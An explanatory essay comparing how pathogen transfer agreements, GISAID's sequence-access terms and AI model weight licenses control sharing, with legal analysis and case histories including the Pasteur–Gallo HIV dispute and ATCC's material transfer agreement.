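# Access by contract: transfer agreements for pathogens, GISAID's terms for virus sequences, and licenses for AI model weights

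## How access by contract works

Under access by contract, the holder of something valuable or dangerous supplies it only to people who accept written terms. The terms set out who may use it, for what purpose, and whether the recipient may pass it on. Microbiologists share pathogens under transfer agreements, GISAID shares virus sequences under its terms of use, and AI developers release model weights under licenses.

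Laboratories ship organisms under a material transfer agreement (MTA), a contract that limits how the recipient may use the material and pass it on. Many of the organisms come from culture collections, which store microorganisms, cells or seeds and supply samples to qualified customers. GISAID, a database of virus sequences that started with influenza, admits only registered users who accept its database access agreement. Those users promise to credit the laboratories behind the data, to try to collaborate with them, and not to share the data with non-users. AI developers attach a license, which permits use on stated conditions, to a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights file can run and modify the model.

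### What a copy costs

Only someone equipped to grow a living sample can make more of it. A virus needs host cells, and a bacterium needs a growth medium. Handling either one requires a freezer, training and, for dangerous organisms, a containment laboratory. A recipient who has all of this may produce a second vial with a few days' work, but the first vial is nearly useless to anyone else. The sample also has to travel physically, usually by courier and with paperwork.

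A sequence file is text. The genome of the virus behind COVID-19 is about 30,000 letters long, which is less data than a phone photo, and copying it costs effectively nothing. Copying millions of genomes costs little more. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) puts the number of viruses in the database behind one user's dashboard at over 17 million. At 30,000 letters each, their genomes would take up about 500 gigabytes before compression, which fits on a portable drive.

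A weights file is much larger than a single genome but no harder to copy. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which an ordinary home connection can download in a few hours. Training a model of that size costs millions of dollars. The holder can run the file offline on their own hardware, so the developer cannot switch the model off the way it could if customers used it through a website.

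Sellers of information faced this gap between the cost of making and the cost of copying long before AI. *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (Easterbrook, 1996), a US federal appeals court decision, describes a telephone database that cost more than $10 million to compile and sold to the public at about $150 for five discs. The seller, ProCD, charged businesses more, but shops could not tell which buyers would resell the listings, so ProCD put a license in the box that limited buyers to non-commercial use.

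### Four jobs

A contract can do four jobs for a provider, and it may do one well and another badly.

- It can screen the applicant: GISAID makes people identify themselves before they receive credentials, and warns that a Gmail or other webmail address is likely to slow the review.
- It can bind the recipient: under the standard MTA between US non-profit institutions, which WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency) reproduces, the material stays in the recipient scientist's own laboratory.
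- It can make copies traceable: the holder of a GISAID data feed, a regular bulk delivery to one named user, has a personal username and password, and in GISAID's *Individual One redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026) those credentials turn up in another laboratory and point back to him.
- It can provide a remedy: under the influenza agreement of GISAID (2011), any breach ends the user's rights automatically, without written notice.

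Screening happens before delivery and doesn't strictly need a contract, since a provider can refuse the request. Binding, tracing and remedies matter after delivery, and they assume that a court or a professional community can find the recipient. An applicant who passes screening under a false name therefore avoids the other three as well.

An online form can create a contract even when no money changes hands. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 302. Contract Formation* (2024), a model jury instruction, requires a plaintiff to prove clear terms, agreement to them and an exchange of something of value. A promise not to do something can count as value, so a free download can be covered by a contract if the user promises not to share the file. Matthew Zeidenberg, who had bought ProCD's discs and resold the listings over the web, argued that the terms printed on the outside of the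 box were the whole contract. Easterbrook rejected this argument because the license appeared on the screen, the software would not run until the user accepted it, and Zeidenberg could have returned the discs. He read the law as enforcing such licenses unless their terms are objectionable on grounds that apply to any contract, such as unconscionability.

### Privity, or what happens when B gives a copy to C

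Suppose A supplies B with a virus strain or a file under a contract that forbids passing it on. B then gives a copy to C, a friend at another institution who has signed no contract.

B broke its promise to A, so in principle A can cut B off, demand the material back if the contract provides for that, and sue. A has no contract with C to sue on because of privity, the rule that a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Under contract law, as Easterbrook put it, "strangers may do as they please". His example was someone who finds a copy of the ProCD product in the street. The license doesn't bind the finder. Copyright does, because it applies to everyone, but the court was willing to assume that nobody could hold copyright in the phone listings. The finder could therefore copy the listings but not the search program, which was protected.

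To bring a claim against C, A therefore needs a right that does not depend on C's consent. Several such rights exist, but how well they apply differs among samples, sequences and weights.

Ownership of a physical object is the most straightforward basis for a claim. If A kept title to the vial when sending it to B, as providers do under the standard university MTA, A can ask a court to order whoever has it to return it. This works less well for files, because C's copy is on C's own disk and A has lost nothing that C could return.

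A patent can also reach C, as a US case about self-replicating seed shows. Monsanto sold soybean seed with a patented resistance to the herbicide glyphosate. Farmers who bought it agreed to plant it for only one season and to save none of the harvest for replanting, though they could sell the harvest as a commodity. Vernon Bowman, a farmer in Indiana, kept to these terms for his main crop. For his riskier late-season crop, he bought cheap beans meant for eating from a grain elevator, planted them and sprayed glyphosate. Many of the plants survived because most local farmers grew Monsanto's variety. Bowman saved their seed to replant the next year, and grew eight crops this way.

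The farmers who supplied the elevator had done what their agreement allowed, and the beans came to Bowman without any license. Monsanto sued him for patent infringement. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), which WIPO reproduces, the Supreme Court upheld an award of $84,456. Justice Kagan wrote that Bowman could eat the beans, feed them to his animals or resell them, but needed permission to grow new ones because that meant making the patented article. She kept the holding narrow, leaving open what happens when an article replicates outside the buyer's control, or when copying it is a necessary but incidental step in using it for something else. Software fits the second description, since a computer has to copy a program to run it.

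A seller can't use a patent to enforce every restriction. In *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc* (2017), a case about printer cartridges, the Supreme Court held, according to Justia's summary, that a patent holder who sells a product exhausts all patent rights in that item, whatever restrictions he attaches to the sale. A promise not to resell may still be enforceable as a contract, but only against the buyer who made it. If A sells B a vial of a patented cell line and B resells it to C, A can't use the patent to stop C from using that vial, but may be able to use it if C grows more cells.

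Copyright suits software and text, but a gene sequence read from a virus looks more like ProCD's listings than like its program. It is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. GISAID's 2011 agreement leaves contributors free to use whatever rights they have against people who never signed it, but it can't give them rights that the law doesn't recognize.

C's liability can also depend on what C knew. According to Oxford University Press's summary of English contract law, an outsider can be liable for intentionally interfering with someone else's contractual right, or for unconscionable conduct if he acquired property after undertaking to honor the claimant's right in it. In California, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2201. Intentional Interference With Contractual Relations* (2025) requires the plaintiff to prove that the outsider knew of the contract, and the verdict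 form in its *CACI No. VF-2200. Inducing Breach of Contract* (2025) adds the question of whether he intended the breach. Under these tests, a person who talks B into leaking a file could be liable, but someone who downloads it a month later from a stranger's link, knowing nothing of A's terms, probably isn't.

Privity traditionally kept outsiders from suing as well. A hospital that collected a virus sample could not enforce a later contract between two laboratories, even one written for its benefit. English law relaxed this rule in 1999. According to Oxford University Press, an outsider identified in the contract can now enforce a term if the contract expressly grants that right or purports to confer a benefit on the outsider, unless the parties clearly intended otherwise. The reform does not let the parties impose duties on an outsider.

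### Sanctions, and what the provider has to prove

| Sanction | What the provider must prove | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of access | Nothing in court, if the contract lets the provider end access at will | The recipient keeps what he already has |
| Demand for deletion or return | That the contract gives this right, if the recipient refuses and the matter goes to court | The provider can rarely check that no copy remains |
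| Damages | A contract, a breach, harm from the breach, and an amount | Hard to calculate for something the provider gave away |
| Injunction (a court order to stop) | A breach or a threatened one, and usually that money would not repair the harm | Does nothing about copies already in other hands |
| Loss of reputation | Enough to convince colleagues or customers | Works only on people with a reputation to protect |

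Cutting off access is the easiest of these to impose, but how well it works depends on whether the recipient will want anything more from the provider. A researcher tracking virus variants needs next week's sequences, while someone with a complete weights file may need nothing further. Under its 2011 agreement, GISAID can suspend access without notice and can end the agreement for any reason or none on thirty days' notice, so it seldom has to prove a breach.

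A demand for deletion ends with the recipient stating that they have complied. GISAID's *Individual Two redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026), for example, includes a letter asking a user to delete a package of data and confirm having done so. GISAID then has to rely on that confirmation unless the data turn up somewhere.

To win damages, a plaintiff has to prove more than the breach. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 303. Breach of Contract* (2025) requires it to prove that there was a contract and that it performed its own obligations or had an excuse. Using the verdict form in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-300. Breach of Contract* (2004), the jury then decides whether the breach harmed the plaintiff and sets a sum for past and future losses. A seed company can point to seed that a farmer would otherwise have bought, but a university that sends out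 a strain for the cost of postage has no lost sale to show, even when nobody disputes the breach.

ProCD asked for an injunction. Zeidenberg's company was still offering the listings online, so an order against it would cut off the supply. Timing matters more for an injunction than for any other sanction. English law allows one against an outsider who interferes with a contract if the contract can still be performed, according to Oxford University Press. Little of the contract may be left to perform once a secret file is on thousands of computers.

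Either party can publicize a dispute without going to court, but the other may respond publicly. In January 2026 GISAID published its reasons for ending four data feeds, identifying the users by profession or project, not by name. GISAID said it did so partly because several of them had publicly given a different account.

### When possession itself is a crime

A contract creates a duty only between the people who made it, but a criminal statute can apply to anyone who holds the item, including people who never agreed to the contract.

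The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to knowingly possess a select agent, a pathogen or toxin on a federal list, without the required registration. The penalty is up to five years in prison. Transferring a select agent to someone the sender knows or has reasonable cause to believe is unregistered carries the same penalty. For certain barred people, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, possession carries up to ten years. A separate section on smallpox sets a minimum of 25 years for knowingly possessing the virus without government authority, and it also covers derivatives containing more than 85 percent of the virus's gene sequence.

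If A's strain is a select agent and C has no registration, C commits an offense by knowingly keeping it, even if C didn't know about A's contract. B may also have committed an offense by handing it over. A doesn't have to sue or prove a financial loss, because a prosecutor brings the case. The government also has powers that a private provider lacks, including warrants to seize biological agents that have no apparent peaceful purpose.

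A material transfer agreement (MTA) and a criminal statute can both cover the same vial, which makes it harder to tell what the contract achieved. A laboratory that never passes on a dangerous pathogen may be honoring its agreement or may fear criminal punishment.

### Reading the record

For each case of access by contract, we need to find out what the contract prevented, how anyone noticed a breach, and what consequences the person responsible faced. The first is the hardest to determine because it depends on what recipients would have done without the contract. They may have behaved well because they feared prosecution, followed professional custom, or found it difficult to grow a virus.

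The second is difficult because people notice some breaches far more easily than others. A recipient who publishes a paper, files for a patent or opens a website leaves a public trace. Zeidenberg, for example, was selling ProCD's listings on the open web. In the correspondence about GISAID's first user, members of another laboratory revealed that they had his credentials by saying that the feed had stopped working for them. Someone who quietly copies a file onto a colleague's drive leaves no record.

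Suppose a provider has 1,000 recipients, 50 of them break the contract by passing on a copy, and the provider has a one-in-fifty chance of discovering each breach. On average it will discover one, but the chance that it discovers none is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. A lack of known breaches is therefore weak evidence of compliance, unless the provider was checking in a way that would have found them. Similarly, a provider with many known breaches may simply audit its users more closely than others do.

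## Virus samples sent between laboratories: HIV in 1983, MERS in 2012 and Ebola in 2019

In 1983 two laboratories were exchanging materials as they looked for the cause of AIDS. Luc Montagnier's group at the Institut Pasteur in Paris had isolated a virus from a patient's lymph node and named it LAV. Robert Gallo, at the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), had discovered the first human retrovirus, and he had given the French group antibodies to distinguish their virus from his. He wanted LAV for comparison. *Institut Pasteur v. United States* (Singer, 1989) reproduces a letter in which Gallo promised to treat the work as a collaboration, send Montagnier the results, and give the infected cells to nobody without his permission.

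Pasteur sent a first shipment in July 1983. In September it sent two more samples, this time with conditions attached, and Mikulas Popovic, a visiting scientist in Gallo's group, signed for them on September 23. Archer (1987), in *Institut Pasteur v. The United States*, a federal appeals court opinion, prints the whole document. It has three conditions:

- The recipient himself, and nobody else, could use the virus, and only for biological, immunological and nucleic acid studies.
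- He could not use it for any industrial purpose without the prior written consent of Pasteur's director.
- He could not pass it on in any form, to companies or to other scientists, without the director's prior written authorization.

The document also warned that the virus might be a biohazard. It had no clause on patents, credit in publications, or what Pasteur could do about a breach.

On April 23, 1984, the US government announced that Gallo had found the cause of AIDS, a virus he called HTLV-III. The same day, his group applied for a patent on a blood test that used the virus. The work went well beyond what the French had published. *A historical reflection on the discovery of human retroviruses* (Vahlne, 2009) credits Gallo's group with 48 isolates from different people and a test that came up positive for 43 of 49 AIDS patients. The group had also found a way to grow the virus in the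 quantities that a test for blood banks required, by infecting a permanent cell line called H9 with a strain called HTLV-IIIB.

According to Singer, the US Patent Office granted the patent for the American test on May 28, 1985, after 13 months, when the usual wait was about 22. Pasteur had applied to patent its own test in Britain in September 1983 and in the United States that December, and its US application was still pending. The Patent Office attributed the difference to the workloads of the offices that handled the two applications. By the end of 1985, the government had licensed five companies to make the American test at a 5 percent royalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French Suing U.S. in Fight for Royalties on AIDS Test*.

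### How the match came out

HIV mutates quickly, so viruses from unrelated patients differ noticeably. Starcich, Hahn and colleagues (1986), in *Identification and Characterization of Conserved and Variable Regions in the Envelope Gene*, compared a copy of HTLV-IIIB with other isolates, letter by letter. An isolate from San Francisco differed from it in 6.3 percent of the letters compared, one from a Haitian patient in 8.6 percent, and LAV in 1.5 percent. The paper, which came from Gallo's laboratory and which he co-wrote, still counted LAV and HTLV-IIIB as two independent isolates.

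Two viruses that similar probably have a common source, but the similarity alone doesn't show which laboratory's virus contaminated the other's cultures. Gallo's group noticed the match in the summer of 1984, and in August Gallo telephoned Montagnier to suggest that the contamination had happened in Paris. This seemed possible, since one of Gallo's colleagues had taken HTLV-IIIB there in May.

The dates of other shipments ruled out contamination at Pasteur by HTLV-IIIB. Malcolm Martin at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), NCI's parent agency, and Murray Gardner at the University of California, Davis, had each received LAV directly from Pasteur in April, before HTLV-IIIB reached Paris. Their LAV also matched HTLV-IIIB. The Cancer Letter's *HHS 'Investigative Memorandum' Revives Controversy Over AIDS Virus, Royalties* (1994) reprints a chronology by the inspector general of the Department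 of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIH. According to the chronology, Gallo told investigators in 1990 that Martin's data had convinced him that the contamination must have happened in his own laboratory. Pasteur could make its case partly because it had also given the virus to other researchers, who could check whether it matched HTLV-IIIB.

Nobody understood until 1991 that virus from a second patient, known as LAI, had contaminated Pasteur's culture from the original patient, known as BRU, between July 20 and August 3, 1983. One of the two September vials therefore held BRU's virus and the other held LAI's, which grew much better in permanent cell lines.

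NIH's integrity office commissioned a study of samples that both laboratories had kept frozen since 1983–85. Chang (1993), in *The Origin of HIV-1 Isolate HTLV-IIIB*, reported a sequence identical to a variant of HTLV-IIIB in the vial containing LAI's virus. The American patient cultures contained six other HIV sequences, none closely related to HTLV-IIIB. A sample from patient LAI contained variants of both LAV and HTLV-IIIB, which would explain why the two were close but not identical. Chang concluded that virus from the French vial had got into Gallo's cultures between October 1983 and early 1984.

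The contract that Popovic signed described the virus as the one that Pasteur had deposited in the French national culture collection on July 15, 1983, a few days before the contamination in Paris. The government could have argued that the vial that mattered didn't contain that virus. Pasteur could have answered that Popovic accepted the conditions for two named samples, whatever was in them. No court considered the point, because the lawsuit was over before anyone knew about the contamination.

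### Accident or misappropriation

The sequences show where HTLV-IIIB came from, but they can't show whether someone in Gallo's laboratory took the French virus deliberately or contaminated a culture with it by mistake.

Popovic said he had pooled material from ten patients, hoping that the fastest-growing virus would take over the cells. If a little of LAI's virus got into that pool, it could have outgrown the others without anyone noticing. Vahlne, a virologist at the Karolinska Institute who thinks Gallo deserved more credit for the discovery of HIV, argues that Gallo had no reason to steal LAI's virus. He had plenty of isolates, five of them growing in permanent cell lines, and he had recommended the first French paper to the journal *Science*. LAI's virus was also well known for contaminating other cultures. Montagnier himself said that at least six other laboratories that received it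 had the same problem.

In a memorandum of June 1994, the inspector general's office doubted that the pool experiment had happened as described. Investigators had found samples from all ten patients, but none of the pool itself, in the laboratory's freezers, and four of the ten contained no HIV. The earliest sample labeled as HTLV-IIIB, from February 1984, contained no virus. The office therefore questioned whether an American virus had ever existed for the French one to contaminate. Joseph Onek, Gallo's lawyer, replied that at least six of the samples held viruses unrelated to LAV, any of which could have started the pool growing.

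Gallo's statements about LAV also changed. In 1986 he swore to the patent office that his laboratory had only temporarily transmitted the French virus to permanent cell lines, but in 1990 he told investigators that the virus's growth had been "significant and continuous". According to the inspector general's chronology, Popovic's group had established two such lines in the autumn of 1983 and renamed them MOV. Gallo had also removed Popovic's description of using LAV as a reference virus from a draft paper, over Popovic's objections. Popovic left earlier drafts of the paper with his sister in Czechoslovakia, in case he had to prove that he had tried to credit the French.

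Official inquiries reached conflicting conclusions. In April 1992, NIH's integrity office found misconduct by Popovic but not by Gallo. A panel named by the National Academy of Sciences criticized that report and accused Gallo of "intellectual appropriation". That December, a successor office found that Gallo had committed misconduct too, over the claim in Popovic's paper that nobody had grown LAV in a permanent cell line. In November 1993, an appeals board cleared Popovic, and the office dropped its case against Gallo. Two federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. A House subcommittee later accused government officials of a cover-up that began soon after the 1984 announcement, according to The Cancer Letter's *Congressional Report Alleges 10-Year Cover-up In Gallo Case*.

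The virus seems more likely to have entered the pool through accidental contamination, given how often the same strain contaminated cultures elsewhere, including at Pasteur. But an accident doesn't explain the edits to the paper or the changing account of whether LAV grew. Researchers could contaminate a culture by accident and still play down how much they used a competitor's virus.

The distinction matters less for a contract claim, because a person who promises not to use a virus industrially normally breaks the promise by doing so, even unknowingly. The better defense concerned what counts as using the virus. Onek said that his clients had patented ways of growing the virus and making a blood test, but not the virus itself. This is a reasonable point about the patent but a weaker answer to the September document, because the test exposed a patient's blood to proteins from virus grown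 in the H9 line, and that virus had come from Paris.

### The lawsuit and the royalties

Pasteur first tried to negotiate. In August 1985 its director, Raymond Dedonder, gave HHS a copy of the signed document and other evidence. HHS replied in September that it found no basis for Pasteur's position. In December, Pasteur sued the United States in the Claims Court, which hears money claims against the federal government. It alleged that the government had breached both the signed document and an implied contract to share results and give proper credit, which Pasteur based on the parties' conduct and the customs of science. It asked for an accounting of the royalties and more than $1 million in damages.

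The government argued that Popovic couldn't have bound it. An NCI official declared that no individual scientist there had authority to commit the United States on patents or royalties, and that Popovic was on a fellowship and wasn't a regular employee. The argument was awkward because the agency sent out its own cell lines under a similar form. But the document did have a weakness, since Pasteur had sent it to a bench scientist to sign.

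The Claims Court dismissed the suit in 1986 without deciding whether there was a valid contract. It assumed for the sake of argument that there was one and treated the shipment as a government purchase of property. The Contract Disputes Act required anyone with a claim of more than $50,000 over such a purchase to take it to an agency contracting officer before going to court, which Pasteur hadn't done.

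Pasteur appealed, and the Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal in 1987. Archer pointed out that the shipment had no buyer or seller, cost the government nothing, and was closer to a gift than a purchase. He thought it would be absurd to make scientists working on a deadly disease follow procurement rules before they could exchange perishable samples. He sent the case back to the Claims Court to decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the United States had broken it, writing that "we express no opinion" on either question.

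No court answered those questions. On March 31, 1987, President Reagan and the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, announced a settlement. In December the parties agreed to dismiss the Claims Court case with prejudice, so Pasteur couldn't bring the same claims again. Each side paid its own costs.

Reagan announced that the two institutions would share the patent and put 80 percent of their royalties toward a new AIDS research foundation (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., France Settle AIDS Test Dispute*). In practice, most of that money went back to the institutions. Each side kept 20 percent of what its own test earned and paid the rest into a pool, from which each took 37.5 percent and the foundation 25 percent. Through 1993, the American side brought in $36.8 million and the French side $5.7 million. Of that total, the United States received $20.1 million, Pasteur $13.9 million and the foundation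 $8.5 million.

Pasteur came to regret the settlement. Its director general, Maxime Schwartz, wrote in June 1994 that it had settled only because American officials insisted that there were two viruses and that they had no document suggesting otherwise. Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, had written on June 8 that no change to the royalties was warranted. The inspector general's memorandum was dated June 10, and by June 23 Varmus had agreed to reopen the discussion. Pasteur had prepared further legal action in case the discussion failed.

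On July 11 the two sides agreed on a new division of the pool. From then on, Pasteur would receive 50 percent, and NIH and the foundation 25 percent each, according to The Cancer Letter's *NIH Acknowledges Role Of Pasteur Virus In AIDS Test* (1994). With royalties of about $6 million a year, the pool would be about $4.8 million, and Pasteur would receive about $600,000 a year more than under the old division. If the new formula had applied from the start, Pasteur would have received about $18.1 million through 1993 and the United States about $15.9 million.

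HHS and NIH also publicly acknowledged that NIH scientists had used a virus from Pasteur to invent the American test. One of Pasteur's lawyers called this "a complete vindication" in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Admits French Role in HIV Test Kit* (1994). The agencies made no admission about the contract, however. Varmus said the agreement took no account of culpability, and he justified the new split by pointing to the American kit's larger sales.

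The signed document didn't keep the virus out of a commercial test, but it gave Pasteur a claim that didn't depend on proving who had invented the test first. Pasteur was also contesting the American patent directly, and in April 1986 the patent office opened a proceeding to decide between the two applications. The 1987 settlement ended both disputes, so we can't tell what the contract claim would have brought Pasteur on its own.

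### MERS and the cost of the contract

Pasteur complained that a recipient had ignored the terms, whereas critics in the dispute over MERS, a coronavirus that causes severe pneumonia, objected to there being any terms.

In June 2012 Ali Mohamed Zaki, a virologist at a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, took a sample from a dying patient and found a virus he couldn't identify. He sent it to Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, where Ron Fouchier's group sequenced it and identified it as a new coronavirus. Erasmus then supplied the virus to other laboratories under a material transfer agreement (MTA) and applied for a patent.

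Ziad Memish, the Saudi deputy health minister, told the World Health Assembly in May 2013 that the MERS virus had left the country without the government's permission and that Erasmus's contract was slowing the development of tests. Margaret Chan, then head of the World Health Organization, took his side and told member states not to let intellectual property interfere with public health. Indonesia had made a related complaint a few years earlier, when it stopped sharing its influenza viruses.

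Erasmus answered that it had sent the virus free of charge to some 40 laboratories and was trying to patent its applications, such as vaccines, not the virus itself. The terms seem to have been ordinary for an MTA, allowing research but requiring consent for commercial use or onward transfer.

The number of laboratories is good evidence that the contract didn't stop distribution, but we can learn little from it about delay. To measure delay, we would need to know how long each laboratory waited between asking and receiving, and how much of the wait was for signatures rather than biosafety checks and shipping permits. We would also need to know who read the terms and decided not to ask. The complaint is weakest for genetic tests, because a laboratory can design one from the sequence alone. European researchers published one in September 2012, within days of the first public report of the virus.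 Antibody tests and vaccine experiments are more likely to need the virus or proteins made from it, so an MTA could slow them more.

Saudi Arabia had little legal recourse because it was not a party to Erasmus's agreements and so could not use them to demand samples or a share of any profits.

### Ebola and henipaviruses from Winnipeg

On March 31, 2019, Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg sent live Ebola viruses and henipaviruses, the group that includes Nipah and Hendra, to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The samples traveled on a commercial flight. As far as is publicly known, nobody signed a material transfer agreement for them.

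The laboratory's managers knew about the shipment. In emails that the Canadian government later released, they asked what the work in Wuhan was for, whether the institute had the certifications it claimed, and whether it had anything that Canada might want in return. A colleague vouched for the institute, and management approved the transfer. The controls on the transfer were Canada's law on human pathogens, its rules for transporting dangerous goods, and Wuhan's assurances about its containment laboratory.

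Public suspicion grew after July 2019, when the laboratory removed Xiangguo Qiu, the scientist who had arranged the shipment, and her husband and colleague, Keding Cheng. Canada's public health agency said their removal was unrelated to the shipment. The agency dismissed both in January 2021. Records released in 2024 describe concerns about undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions.

Biosafety and transport rules can keep a virus from leaking in transit and can require the sender to check that the recipient is equipped to handle it. They do much less to control what the recipient does with the virus afterward. An MTA could have limited the permitted experiments and barred Wuhan from passing the viruses on, as Pasteur's document did. Enforcing those terms would have been hard, because Canada would have had to learn of a breach inside a Chinese state laboratory and then find a court that could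 act on it. An MTA might have been most useful before the shipment, because someone would have had to write down what the viruses were for.

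## The American Type Culture Collection and its transfer agreement

The American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a nonprofit in Manassas, Virginia, stores bacteria, viruses, cell lines and other materials that scientists deposit, and sells samples from a catalog. It gets requests from institutions all over the world and decides on them with a standard form and a standard contract, whereas the Winnipeg laboratory decided whether to trust Wuhan through a handful of emails. Every institution that opens an ATCC account must sign a material transfer agreement (MTA).

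### Placing an order

An ATCC account belongs to an organization, not to an individual scientist. ATCC asks applicants for the organization's name, type, country and tax number, and checks the status of any applicant that claims to be a nonprofit. It rejects applicants that give a home address or a post office box for deliveries.

For each delivery address, the applicant chooses a biosafety level and agrees to its requirements. According to ATCC's *Biosafety Level*, level 1 covers material not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults, and level 3 covers agents that may cause serious or lethal disease if inhaled. ATCC doesn't distribute level 4 organisms, such as Ebola.

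Three people then sign electronically:

- The applicant signs as the person making the request.
- A biosafety officer confirms that the organization complies with the chosen biosafety level.
- A legal signatory, such as a technology transfer officer, signs the MTA. ATCC skips this signature if the organization already has an agreement on file.

The legal signatory must have full authority to bind the organization. In the HIV dispute, Pasteur had only the signature of a visiting scientist, who the US government argued couldn't commit the government to anything. Secondary schools can also apply, with a teacher or principal as biosafety officer.

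ATCC reviews the application once everyone has signed. After approval, a user can order online, naming the person who will use each item and accepting the terms again at checkout. Customers in Europe, China, Canada and many other places buy through a distributor instead.

Customers also need a government permit for some organisms. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issues permits for certain animal pathogens and plant pests, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues them for certain agents that infect people. Under ATCC's *Permits and Restrictions*, a customer who orders without the necessary permit has two months to supply it before ATCC cancels the order. Foreign customers must provide any import license before shipment.

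ATCC learns from these steps who the customer is, where the samples will go and who takes responsibility for them. The account application does not require customers to say what experiments they plan. Someone with bad intentions at a real institution could therefore pass if the institution's officers were willing to sign.

### What the customer agrees to

Version 7.1 of ATCC's *Material Transfer Agreement*, from 2021, allows research and forbids any use in humans. Commercial use needs a separate license. This includes selling the material, manufacturing with it, running paid tests and using it in clinical trials. Drug companies that want to screen compounds on certain ATCC materials also have to sign an addendum. Under the version that ATCC (2026) issued in January, they pay a yearly fee for each material.

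Customers can grow more material from the vial they receive, so the agreement also covers progeny, meaning unmodified descendants such as "virus from virus" or "cell from cell". ATCC and the depositor keep ownership of both the original material and its progeny.

An altered organism, or "modification" in the contract, has more than one owner. If a laboratory adds a gene for a glowing protein to an ATCC bacterium, it owns the new strain, but ATCC and the depositor still own the ATCC material inside it. The laboratory needs a license to use the strain commercially. It fully owns something it made with ATCC material only if the product contains none of that material.

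The contract also treats characteristic sequence data as a derivative of the organism. Taken literally, this would stop a laboratory from sending the genome of an ATCC strain to any outsider except a collaborator or contractor. But the contract also requires customers to credit ATCC in any publication that contains information derived from its materials, so ATCC clearly expects them to publish some of what they learn. A reader who copied a published sequence would have made no agreement with ATCC.

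Version 7.1 contains little on safe handling. It requires the customer to obey the law and get every permit needed to receive, handle, store, transfer and dispose of the material. ATCC's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2010) was more explicit. It required the purchaser to acknowledge that level 2 and 3 materials are known pathogens and to take "all appropriate safety and handling precautions". ATCC now puts its biosafety requirements in the account application.

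The customer also takes on most of the financial risk. If bacteria escaped and the victims sued ATCC, the customer would have to cover the claims, except to the extent of ATCC's gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Public institutions take on liability only as far as the law allows. ATCC caps its own liability to the customer at one year's fees.

After any breach, ATCC can stop shipments without notice and end the agreement immediately. The customer acknowledges that a breach may cause irreparable injury, which would help ATCC ask a court for an injunction. But Version 7.1 has no general clause requiring customers to destroy their samples when the agreement ends. ATCC would have to rely on its ownership of the material or ask a court to order the samples' return.

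### Passing material on

Under the 2010 agreement, the customer could use ATCC material only in the laboratory of one named investigator. Giving it to anyone else, for any reason, required ATCC's written agreement. In 2020 ATCC loosened these rules for noncommercial research. Customers who have signed the newer agreement can now make several kinds of transfer without asking first, unless the depositor or a regulator has imposed stricter terms on that item:

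- Employees of the same organization can share material for the research project. The organization must warn them not to send it elsewhere, and must keep a record that ATCC can ask to see.
- Research collaborators and contractors can receive modifications and unmodified derivatives, such as purified proteins, for noncommercial work. They have to promise in writing not to pass them on, and collaborators must return or destroy them when the project ends.
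- A laboratory that has published a modified organism can share it for noncommercial use under the journal's rules.
- A scientist who changes jobs can take modified organisms along if the old employer agrees and the new one has an MTA with ATCC.

The customer has to notify ATCC of transfers outside the organization. ATCC runs a portal for this and rejects requests for a login made from personal email addresses.

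Customers still can't give a collaborator the original material or its progeny. The collaborator has to order his own, which requires account approval and gives ATCC another sale. A customer's sister companies count as outsiders. The contract also bars customers from putting ATCC material in a repository or core facility (a shared laboratory that serves many research groups), because these could end up supplying ATCC's customers.

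The Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement (UBMTA), the standard 1995 contract between US nonprofit institutions, handles the same problems somewhat differently. An institution signs the master agreement once, and each shipment then needs only a short implementing letter naming the material and the scientists providing and receiving it.

| | UBMTA (1995) | ATCC, Version 7.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
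| Use inside the institution | The named scientist and people under his direct supervision | Employees working on the research project |
| Unmodified progeny for an outside scientist | He asks the original provider | He orders from ATCC |
| Modified organisms for outside scientists | Nonprofit institutions, for research and teaching, under a further agreement | Collaborators, contractors and, after publication, other noncommercial users |
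| Price | Free, or a fee that covers costs | Catalog price |
| If the provider ends the agreement | 30 days' notice, with up to a year to finish research unless the provider has cause | Immediate, after a breach |

The text that WIPO reproduces is more favorable to other researchers in some ways. The provider agrees to supply scientists who want to replicate the recipient's work, as far as stocks allow, and nothing in the contract may prevent or delay publication of the results. The agreement also ends once the material becomes generally available, for example through a catalog, and the least restrictive terms on offer then apply. If a university sends a colleague a strain under strict terms and later lets a collection distribute it under looser ones, the strict terms could therefore cease to apply.

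The UBMTA is stricter, however, about leftover material. When the research ends, the recipient must stop using the material and, if the provider asks, return or destroy what remains.

ATCC also manages a second collection, BEI Resources, under a different contract. The US government funds BEI, which supplies organisms and reagents for research on infectious diseases. The agreement in Law Insider's *Common Contracts* names ATCC as a party, but only as a contractor to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and describes BEI as separate from ATCC's other collections. Scientists who have vials from both therefore need to check which agreement covers a vial before they share it.

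### Larry Wayne Harris and the plague bacteria

In May 1995 ATCC, then in Rockville, Maryland, sold three vials of freeze-dried *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, to Larry Wayne Harris. He inspected wells and tanks for Superior Labs, a food testing company in Ohio, and his only certification was for testing drinking water for bacteria. The Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria* reported a price of $300. Police alleged Harris had falsely claimed to own a laboratory, and an ATCC vice president said he had presented himself as a qualified microbiologist. Superior Labs fired him and said he had used its certification without permission.

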